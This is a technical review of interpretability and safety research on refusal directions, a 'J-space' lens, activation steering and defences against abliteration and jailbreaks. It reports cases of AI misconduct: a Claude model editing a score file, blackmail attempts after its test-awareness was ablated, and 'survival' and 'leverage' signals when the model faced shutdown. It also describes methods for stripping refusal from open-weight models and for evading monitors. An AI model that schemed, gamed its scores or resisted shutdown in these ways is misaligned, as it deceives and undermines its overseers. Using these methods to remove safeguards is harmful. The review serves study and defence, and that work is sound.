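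The result doesn't carry over to every model with a workspace. Two other models differed only in their training data. One combined messages with its memory, while the other passed on finished answers, yet accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both. He and Wu also applied their tests at a single point inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, but they didn't test Claude, where information can travel by many routes. For Claude, the layer timing and the France swap are the closest evidence that the workspace contributes to the reasoning.

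### Reading unspoken suspicion and deception

Anthropic has used the lens to audit Claude. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. While the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens returned "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "manipulation" appeared while the model typed the false values.

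The lens can also detect an attempted hijacking. An auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic deploying unsafe models. The model left them out of its reply without explanation, but "fake", "injection" and "fraud" had appeared in the lens while the model was reading them. A monitor reading the lens could have flagged the attempt.

Researchers chose these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how often the lens misses something. Gurnee and colleagues ran more systematic tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens often showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of its responses, but hardly ever at the start of a normal model's. Another had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used to train it. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" even when the question was simple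 arithmetic, while the logit lens showed neither word.

They also gave the lens to an automated investigator, which had to check 18 statements about Opus 4.6's reasoning in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well as an investigator using natural-language autoencoders, a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in sentences. It did worse on the other two. The correct answers came partly from the autoencoders, so the comparison favoured them. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes using the lens to compare how strongly different models, or compressed versions of one model, register danger.

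### Removing the recognition of a test

Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the email test, but that may be because it suspected it was being tested. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" throughout the middle layers. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each, with and without the edit.

| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
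| Model stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the edit made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. The model still declined in most of the edited runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so suspicion accounts for only part of its good behaviour. But the edited model was compared with an unedited one, and ablating a similar number of unrelated words might also have affected its judgement.

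This was a diagnostic edit by the developer, not an outside attack. It required access to Claude's activations while the model ran, which users of a hosted model don't have. It also removed Claude's suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic hadn't built as a safeguard against blackmail. But the arithmetic is the same as for ablating refusal. Anthropic has published code for computing the lens, so anyone could attempt a similar edit on an open-weight model.

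Changing the prompt can weaken the same signal. Gurnee and colleagues scored how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" registered in the lens while Opus 4.6 worked through 11 sets of evaluation prompts. Rewriting the prompts to look like real use lowered the average score in every set, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. A user might therefore reduce a model's suspicion by making a scenario more realistic, without any access to its activations. The experiment did not test whether the model then behaved worse.

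### Training honesty into the J-space

A developer can also put content into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as what the most honest course would be, and trained it to reply with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarize work in which an agent had planted a software bug and presented the bug as a discovery. In the other, it played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The researchers repeated the tests after ablating the vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active with training.

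| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, ablated | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, ablation erased nearly all of the improvement. A developer had made the model more honest through a set of vectors, and someone able to remove them could undo the work. The refusal direction can also be used in both ways. The other test is less clear, because ablation made both versions more deceptive and the trained one kept about three-quarters of its advantage. Much of that improvement must therefore lie outside the chosen vectors.

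### Behaviour that bypasses the J-space

Claude can do many tasks without the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Ablating the ten most active J-space vectors at each position in most of the middle layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests or judgements of sentiment. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour that training has made automatic might also bypass the J-space, in which case a monitor that reads only the lens would miss it.

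The lens also has one vector per token, so it handles concepts with names longer than one token badly. For example, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". An extended version can return whole words, but it needs a vocabulary chosen in advance and sometimes shows the answer without an intermediate step.

Refusal seems to depend less on the J-space than two-step reasoning does. Young also tested a J-space abliteration method that computes its direction from the lens and from words typical of refusals. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that two small models still refused.

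| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 88.5% |
| One J-space direction | 52.6% | 73.8% |
| Difference of averages | 20.6% | 54.6% |
| Four directions together | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Optimized edit with no chosen direction | 4.7% | 18.9% |

The J-space edit removed the least refusal in both models, although in Qwen3.5-4B it was only 19 points behind the difference-of-averages edit, which is within the variation Young estimates between runs. All the edits were also limited in how much they could change the model's answers to harmless prompts. These models are probably far smaller than the versions of Claude in which Anthropic studied the J-space, so their workspaces may be less developed.

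Refusal may use the J-space even though Young's J-space edit did little to remove refusal. He and Wu built a model with a second route between its modules, and switching off the workspace had almost no effect even though the model was using it. Later computation can also rebuild what a narrow edit removes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Ablating one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers intact, but ablating ten directions left only six intact. A J-space edit that removed several refusal directions might therefore work much better than Young's, which removed one.

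*J-Anchor* (2026) uses the lens to protect refusal instead. Prefill attacks, which supply the opening words of the answer, can suppress refusal without fully erasing the model's internal signs of danger. The defence uses the lens to find directions for refusal and harmfulness, measures them just before the answer begins, and restores the refusal signal if it drops during the answer. If refusal in the J-space proves easy to strengthen, and removing it there still leaves most refusals in place, developers would have a control that helps them more than attackers.

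## Trials of steering for useful ends and its effect on jailbreak resistance

Operators usually steer a model for ordinary reasons, such as to stop it refusing innocent questions or to make it answer in a fixed format. They do this by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. If the vector also weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests, it makes the model easier to jailbreak.

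### How a steering vector changes the answer

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (April 2026) traced how refusal vectors take effect in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections, each running from one component's output to a later component's input. They ran the model on the same text with and without steering and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the next word. When they steered the model again but held all except the most important 8–11% of connections at their unsteered values, they reproduced 85% of the effect.

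In the two smaller models, they repeated this with two vectors found by optimization. These vectors and the usual difference of averages pointed in different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector also worked for the others. A random set twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. Refusal may therefore have a bottleneck in the computation after the edit, one that many different vectors can reach.

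Cheng and colleagues found that the same connections carried the effect of steering whether it made a model refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. However, they pooled the two cases when they ranked the connections, and ranking each case separately might have produced different sets. They studied only refusal, at one layer per model.

Steering mostly changed the content that attention heads pass on and had little effect on which tokens they attend to. Freezing the attention pattern reduced steering's success by 8.8% on average, while freezing the content reduced it by 64%. A defence that damps attention links would therefore probably do little against steering, unlike adversarial suffixes, which work largely by drawing attention to themselves.

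### Gains and side effects

Steering can give an operator useful control, but it often makes the model somewhat less capable. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. For each behaviour, he chose the most effective strength that kept losses on three ability tests within a limit, then checked that setting on new data. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings still worked and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% when the limit was three points.

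Some settings may have failed the one-point limit by chance, because Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was below the limit, and each test had at most 1,500 questions. Settings that passed could still damage abilities that the three tests didn't measure.

Side effects on other behaviours are also common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others on average. A typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. For some pairs of behaviours, the direction of the side effect depended on which one was steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough.

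### Harmless goals, weaker resistance

Steering's side effects on refusal matter most when users are trying to jailbreak the model. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Externalities* with attackers who could only write prompts and read the replies. They steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either to comply with requests or to write answers in JSON, a data format that other software can read.

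Both steering vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised Llama-2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But JSON steering also raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2. In Llama-3 8B, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% while raising attack success from 2% to 38.5%.

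Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded in 77% of cases against the original Llama-2, 88.75% against the JSON-steered version, and 95% against the compliance-steered version. Two other automated attacks showed the same pattern on 50 requests, but in those tests JSON steering added only two or three successes, which could be due to chance.

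The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result. Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by finding a direction that separates refusals from compliant replies and reversing it. They used only harmless requests, but the operator was still subtracting a refusal direction, as an attacker would. The JSON vector had no connection to refusal.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to prevent this damage. They steered four models to reduce over-refusal, using five methods designed or trained to preserve refusal of harmful requests. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests, both on their own and combined with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

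| Steering method | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Plain harmful requests handled safely | Jailbreaks handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | 92% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 87% | 25% |
| Vector trained on example answers | 88% | 98% | 36% |
| Probe and example answers combined | 89% | 94% | 32% |
| Over-refusal direction with true refusal removed | 93% | 94% | 30% |

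Steering lowered one model's resistance to jailbreaks by 19 to 30 percentage points, or 35–55% of its original level. The other three models lost 5 to 18 points. An operator who tested only plain harmful requests would still have approved most of the steering methods.

In three of the four models, the method that reduced over-refusal least also weakened jailbreak resistance least. This fits the claim that control and vulnerability rise together, but the comparison is between steering methods within each model, so it doesn't test whether models with more concentrated refusal are more vulnerable.

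Vectors for character traits can have the same effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With either of two simple jailbreak templates, steering toward some traits often raised it by more than 30 points.

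Steering can change jailbreak resistance in either direction, by as much as 57 points one way and 50 the other. Steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak. So did steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. An operator can't tell from a trait's name whether steering toward it is safe.

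### Why jailbreaks reveal the damage

Goyal and Daumé propose that the model represents disguised harmful requests much like harmless ones, so a vector that makes it more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones.

Suppose, as in the three-number model, that a model refuses when the reading along the refusal direction is above 3. A plain harmful request has a reading of 5, an innocent question about a stage knife 3.5, and a harmful request inside a jailbreak 3.2, so the model refuses all three. To make the model answer the knife question, the operator subtracts 0.6 from every reading, which lowers them to 4.4, 2.9 and 2.6. The model now answers the jailbreak too, but an ordinary safety test would miss this because the model still refuses the plain harmful request. No shift along this direction can make the model answer the innocent question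 and still refuse the jailbreak, because the jailbreak has the lower reading.

The direct evidence for this overlap is suggestive. When Goyal and Daumé projected Qwen2.5-7B's activations onto two dimensions, jailbroken requests lay much closer to harmless ones than plain harmful requests did. In a similar projection of steered models by Xiong and colleagues, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed into the harmless region under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. Such projections distort distances, so the percentages mean little on their own.

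Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, where a small shift can determine whether the model starts to refuse.

### Whether the refusal direction predicts the damage

If benign steering vectors weaken jailbreak resistance by opposing the refusal direction, an operator could check a vector's cosine with that direction before using it. Li and colleagues found that this cosine strongly predicted a vector's effect on attack success in five of their six models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 for one of the jailbreak templates. There was no clear relationship in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B.

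Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the average shift in attack success by only about 11–25% in those five models, although the correlation implied that it would remove most of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also act on other refusal directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. The correlation may also overstate the direction's role, since it rests on only about nine vectors per model, judging by the reported significance levels.

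Ong and colleagues tested 46 to 51 vectors per model and found no such relationship. The correlations between a vector's closeness to the refusal direction and how much it increased refusal were slightly negative (−0.11 to −0.22) but not distinguishable from zero. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A difference between the tests might explain it. Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline prompts without jailbreaks, and a small shift from steering may change the outcome only when a jailbreak has already brought the request near the refusal threshold.

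Until someone runs both tests on the same vectors, a low cosine is poor evidence that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues' method predicts behaviour in general better than cosine does, by estimating how a vector's effect changes as it passes through later layers. For the largest effects it predicted, the method got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. They haven't tested it on jailbreaks, so an operator still needs to try jailbreaking the steered model before releasing it.

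Xiong and colleagues also tried including harmful prompts when they computed the compliance vector. In a preliminary test, this reduced the damage and kept the benefit.

### Steering as a defence

To stop jailbreaks, an operator can also steer a model toward refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that passes information between tokens through a recurrent update instead of attention. They computed the refusal direction from each layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. They tested applying the direction to every prompt and applying it only to prompts that a probe classified as harmful.

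They compared this with conditional activation steering, a 2025 method by Lee and colleagues. That method also steers only when a detector fires, but it takes its steering direction from the residual stream. The first three columns show the success rates of three kinds of jailbreak.

| Defence | Supplied opening | Roleplay | Fictional framing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
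| New-output direction, every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| New-output direction, only when the probe fires | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Conditional activation steering | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

Steering only when the probe fires kept all the protection without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Conditional activation steering had figures of 100% because it broke the model's answers into repetitive text, which the judge counted as compliance. Only 9.5% of the answers to harmful requests were coherent, so the 100% figures don't mean that the method helped attackers.

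To find out why one direction worked and the other failed, Bosco and Srinivasan applied pushes of equal size at different places. The direction from the new output held attack success to 6% whether they added it to that output or to the residual stream. The direction from the residual stream gave 100% attack success, again with broken text. The result depended on where they measured the direction, not where they applied it. However, Arditi and colleagues and others have induced refusal with directions from the residual stream, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that theirs could also work within a narrow range of low strengths.

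The defence's effect came mostly from the probe, since returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired worked just as well as steering. On a harder set of harmless requests, the fixed refusal method wrongly refused 47.5% and steering wrongly refused 46.3%, so the probe's mistakes limit both. Roleplay remained a weakness, and steering did nothing against it in Mistral 7B.

The direction used to defend Falcon-Mamba also makes it easy to attack. Removing the direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 10.5% to 41.5%. Removing a refusal direction taken from Llama-3.1-8B and rotated to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations worked as well, raising the share to 44.0%. Developers could use such a transfer to protect a new kind of model with few labelled examples, but attackers could also use it to remove refusal from a model if they can edit its weights.

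### Larger models

Several results suggest that steering works less well in larger models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the effect of steering shrank as models grew. In all three models tested, steering away from refusal also worked much better than steering toward it, which favours attackers.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes an informal attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post's author suspects that a specific false fact is an unusually hard target. A commenter who used another steering method saw no clear limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia models. The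 number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, though most of the increase came before 2.8 billion.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that steering disturbs safety more in larger models. The table gives the average size of the change in attack success, whether up or down, across all the traits and steering strengths they tested.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Supplied opening | Refusal phrases forbidden |
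|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 points | 13.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 points | 20.6 points | 15.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 points | 12.7 points | 17.9 points |

The trend appears only under jailbreaks, and even then the 14-billion-parameter model moved more than the largest one in one of the two attacks. On plain harmful requests, the largest model moved least.

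The two sets of results can both be right. Making a model assert a false fact means overriding knowledge that a large model may store in many places, whereas a jailbreak may need to shift the model only slightly to get an answer. A larger model could therefore be harder for its operator to steer but no safer against jailbreaks. None of these studies separates the effect of size from that of differences in training, and the evidence on safety comes from one model family.

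Larger models may also recover from steering partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models toward irrelevant subjects while they answered ordinary questions. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B said it had made a mistake and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. The other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, did this in less than 1% of theirs. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. If developers could strengthen this resistance, it might protect a model from attackers who edit its activations, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that it could also block steering meant to make the model safer.

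## Trials of training that spreads, hides or isolates the refusal signal

If concentration makes refusal fragile, training a model to spread out its refusal signal should make the model harder to attack. Comparing released models is a poor test of this because they differ in many other ways. Several teams have instead trained or edited copies of the same model differently and attacked each version. Few also checked whether a developer could still steer the modified models.

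### Varying how refusals begin

Labunets traces the concentration to repetitive training data, in which many refusals open with the same words. Training a model to begin its answer with a particular token r produces this gradient at the last layer:

g = Wp − w_r

Here w_r is the output vector of that token, and Wp is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", w_r is the same for every harmful request, so training pushes the activations for those requests in much the same direction. Varying the opening words makes these directions differ.

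The stable rank of the openings is the number of refusals divided by the number that share the most common first token. For 40 refusals, it is 1 if they all start with the same token, and 8 if eight different tokens each start five refusals.

Labunets fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy trained on refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank in their activations, and ablating one direction removed fewer of their refusals.

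This is the most direct evidence that concentration causes fragility, because the experiment varied the openings and kept the questions the same. But the copies needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, and Labunets did not try removing several directions at once. An attacker who could find and remove them all might succeed as often as before. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence, and he didn't test steering.

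### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

A developer can also train a model to refuse when the refusal signal is missing. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ablated the refusal direction for some harmful requests during training and trained the model to refuse them anyway, which it can only do by using other evidence of harm. They recomputed the direction every four steps because training changes it, and included harmless requests so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

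They expected this to help against jailbreaks as well as edits. In three models, four kinds of jailbreak had shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and resetting the activations' level along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests stopped nearly all of them. This is limited evidence that the jailbreaks worked by lowering that level, because raising it makes models refuse even harmless requests and so could stop a jailbreak that works in some other way.

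The table shows the success of three kinds of attack, averaged over three judges. The last two columns show the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests each model answered and its score on general knowledge.

| Model and training | Direction ablated | Adversarial suffixes | Automatic rewriting | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, original | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
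| Llama-3 8B, ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 98.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3 8B, ablation during training | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 97.6% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 85.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 92.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B, ablation during training | 21.1% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 88.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 92.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 89.2% | 52.0% |
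| Gemma 7B, ablation during training | 18.8% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 88.7% | 52.4% |

In Llama-3, training on the same requests without ablation barely helped, so the benefit came from the ablation. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone cut the success rate of ablation attacks to 44.2%, so extra safety data accounts for part of the gain there. The side effects were small. The largest was a drop of four percentage points in the share of harmless requests that Mistral answered.

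Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely despite disturbances to its activations, gave Llama-3 the best protection against suffix attacks but little against ablation. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar gap between their text attack and steering. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that resists jailbreaks will also resist edits.

Some suffixes still worked after ablation training, often by making the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from standard English instructions, so the training may have covered those cases poorly. Their attacks also ablated only one direction at a time.

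They did not measure steering, which the training may or may not have weakened. Adding the direction might still trigger refusals, since the training never taught the model to ignore a strong signal. Subtracting it to correct over-refusal might also still work, because the training ablated it only on harmful requests. If so, developers could correct over-refusal with an edit that gives attackers little, and the trade-off between easy steering and resistance to hijacking would not hold.

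A related method ablates the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training, so that the model learns to rebuild refusal after losing it. Young reports that the method cut attack success by about 95%.

### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to write extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then explain why the request is unethical. They trained three models on 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers, then abliterated each model using the direction that removed the most refusal while leaving at least 70% of its answers coherent.

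| Model | Refusals before and after abliteration | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100% and 20.7% | 47.5% and 46.8% |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusals | 100% and 92.7% | 46.4% and 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% and 15.1% | 65.6% and 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100% and 90.9% | 65.0% and 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% and 13.6% | 60.9% and 59.6% |
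| Qwen2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100% and 96.7% | 59.6% and 54.4% |

The training lowered general knowledge scores by at most 1.3 points. Abliteration then removed little of the trained models' refusal behavior and, in two of the three, reduced ability more than it had in the original versions.

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute this to the signal spreading over many dimensions. As evidence, they report that abliteration reduced the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by less in the retrained models. In Llama-2, the distance fell from 112 to 83 in the original model and from 75 to 61 in the retrained one. After abliteration, the retrained model had the smaller separation but still refused 92.7% of requests, compared with 20.7% for the original, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

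Two other explanations are possible. The refusal now comes after an overview, so the refusal signal may have moved later in the answer without spreading over more directions. The main comparison was with the original models, so some of the benefit may come from training on thousands of extra safety examples, whatever their length. A comparison with models trained on short refusals to the same prompts would separate these effects. The researchers also did not test whether extended refusals make over-refusal harder to correct by steering.

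### Hiding the direction

A developer can make the refusal direction harder to find without making refusal less concentrated. In *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, Truong edits the matrices that write the refusal signal so that they write random substitutes, or aliases, then adjusts the matrices that read the signal so that the model behaves as before. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than 0.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the loss of refusal by 14.7 points but harmed the model's usefulness more.

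A refusal signal that has only been rotated is still easy to find. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (3, 0) in the original model, and by (0, 3) after the developer rotates the signal. A direction taken from the original model no longer works, but the difference is as large as before, and anyone who measures it in the edited model finds the new direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) tested three linear defences in this way, and attacks on them still succeeded in 68%, 86% and 92% of cases.

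The paper's own method plants a large decoy signal that appears on harmful requests but doesn't control refusal. If the real signal is (3, 0) and the decoy adds (0, 10), the average activations on harmful and harmless requests differ by (3, 10), which is only 17 degrees from the decoy. Where the real signal is present without the decoy, ablating that direction lowers the real signal only from 3 to about 2.75. But if the decoy always rose in proportion to the real signal, ablation would remove both, which may be one reason the method uses a nonlinear decoy.

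The decoys cut the success rate of standard ablation from more than 85% to less than 10% across six model families, according to *Decoy Direction Optimization*. Against an automated tool that edits the weights, they cut it from 88.7% to 18%. The decoys need careful design, since random ones left ablation working 72.3% of the time in Llama-3 8B, compared with 85.1% with no defence. They take 30 to 450 times less compute than defences that retrain the model. But attackers who adapted to the decoys succeeded up to 65% of the time, compared with 58% against retrained models.

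The gap between 18% and 65% reflects a limit of decoys, which distort estimates of the refusal direction but leave the real mechanism where it was. The difference of averages is vulnerable because it infers the direction from whatever distinguishes harmful requests. A method that judges edits by their effect on the model's answers uses different evidence, so the same decoy may not mislead it. Young therefore expects such defences to lose value if attackers stop estimating directions.

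Decoys would also mislead well-meaning people. An outside researcher who computes a refusal direction to monitor an open-weight model would get the false one. A developer who knows where the decoys are can still steer along the real direction, but has this advantage only while their locations stay secret.

Defences against one kind of attack can also fail against another. Young cites a test by Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) of defences built to withstand fine-tuning. Attackers tried 96 weight edits on each protected version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the best edit succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% on the unprotected model. Training a model to keep refusing through many small updates evidently does little to prepare it for one large, targeted change, and 96 attempts give the attacker many chances to find a weak point.

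According to Young, Russinovich (2026) accepts that attackers will remove refusal and tries to make its removal useless to them. Once refusal is removed, his models answer most hazardous requests with false information.

### An explicit safety switch

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, deliberately concentrated the refusal signal in a single bit. They inserted a module halfway through Llama-3.2-1B that reads the whole request and classifies it as safe (1) or unsafe (0). They then trained the later layers on harmless requests, each paired once with a helpful answer and a bit of 1, and once with a refusal and a bit of 0. Because the request was identical both times, the model had to rely on the bit to choose between helping and refusing.

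They tested the model on harmless but alarming requests and on harmful ones, first setting the bit by hand and then letting the module set it.

| Setting | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit held at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit held at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the module | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Control is simple for the developer, because one number shows how the model has classified a request and changing it changes the response. The weakness is the classifier, which rejected a question about how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill". The module also lowered scores on general knowledge from 46.2% to 41.7% and on school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the decline to narrow training data, which contained no mathematics.

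On a hosted model, only the operator can flip the bit directly, while a user has to write text that the module misclassifies. Across three sets of harmful questions and four prompt templates, such attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on average, compared with 24% for the original model. However, the model also refused two-thirds of alarming but harmless questions, and a model that refuses so often would be hard to jailbreak in any case. A template that adds a suffix was more successful. On one set of questions it worked about 20% of the time, compared with 5.8% against a version of Llama fine-tuned only on helpful answers.

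Anyone who downloaded the model could hold the bit at 1. The model would then refuse 39% of harmful requests, about as many as the original Llama, so this removes the protection Feng and colleagues added but leaves Llama's existing refusals largely intact. They say a deployed version would need access controls on the bit, but these can't protect a downloaded copy.

### More robust models with an equally concentrated signal

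A model can become much harder to jailbreak while its refusal signal stays concentrated. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B against a pool of adversarial suffixes that they updated as the model changed. At several stages, they attacked the model with a fixed set of saved suffixes and with new ones optimized for that stage. The last column of the table comes from 60 harmless prompts.

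| Training steps | Success of saved suffixes | Success of fresh suffixes | Alarming but harmless requests refused | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

At first the model resisted every attack because it refused everything. As it became more useful, it became easier to jailbreak, and tests with the saved suffixes greatly understated how much easier.

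Throughout, the effective rank of the refusal signal stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27, where 1 means a single direction. The best direction for controlling refusal with little effect on harmless prompts moved from layer 24 to the model's first layer. It also moved there in a copy that Lan and colleagues had fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, yet saved suffixes succeeded against that copy 50–59% of the time. So neither a wider signal nor its new location explains the robustness. This doesn't contradict Labunets, because that study tested ablation and these attacks were text. Lan and colleagues also computed the rank from average activations, which would hide differences between individual requests.

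Ablation usually reduces refusals, but at step 500, ablating three directions in the first layer raised refusals of harmless requests from 22.8% to 96.8%. It also cut the success of saved suffixes to zero and reduced clearly helpful answers from 25% to 3.3%. An operator could use this edit to make the model refuse nearly everything in an emergency, but not to make it refuse more selectively.

### Whether robust models are harder to steer

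In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreak resistance and steering in the same models. They used three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers; reasoning-augmented training, which added written reasons for each safety decision; and preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, and then the share of 250 harmless but alarming requests that the model refused.

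| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% and 59.6% | 44.2% and 36.0% | 35.3% and 62.4% |
| Reasoning-augmented | 45.3% and 42.8% | 38.6% and 0.8% | 36.6% and 24.0% |
| Preference optimization | 21.8% and 34.4% | 3.4% and 31.6% | 18.8% and 32.0% |

Preference optimization gave the best resistance to jailbreaks in all three models, and it doesn't seem to have done so by spreading refusal out. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization both produced refusal that depended about equally on many components, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 3.4% after preference optimization.

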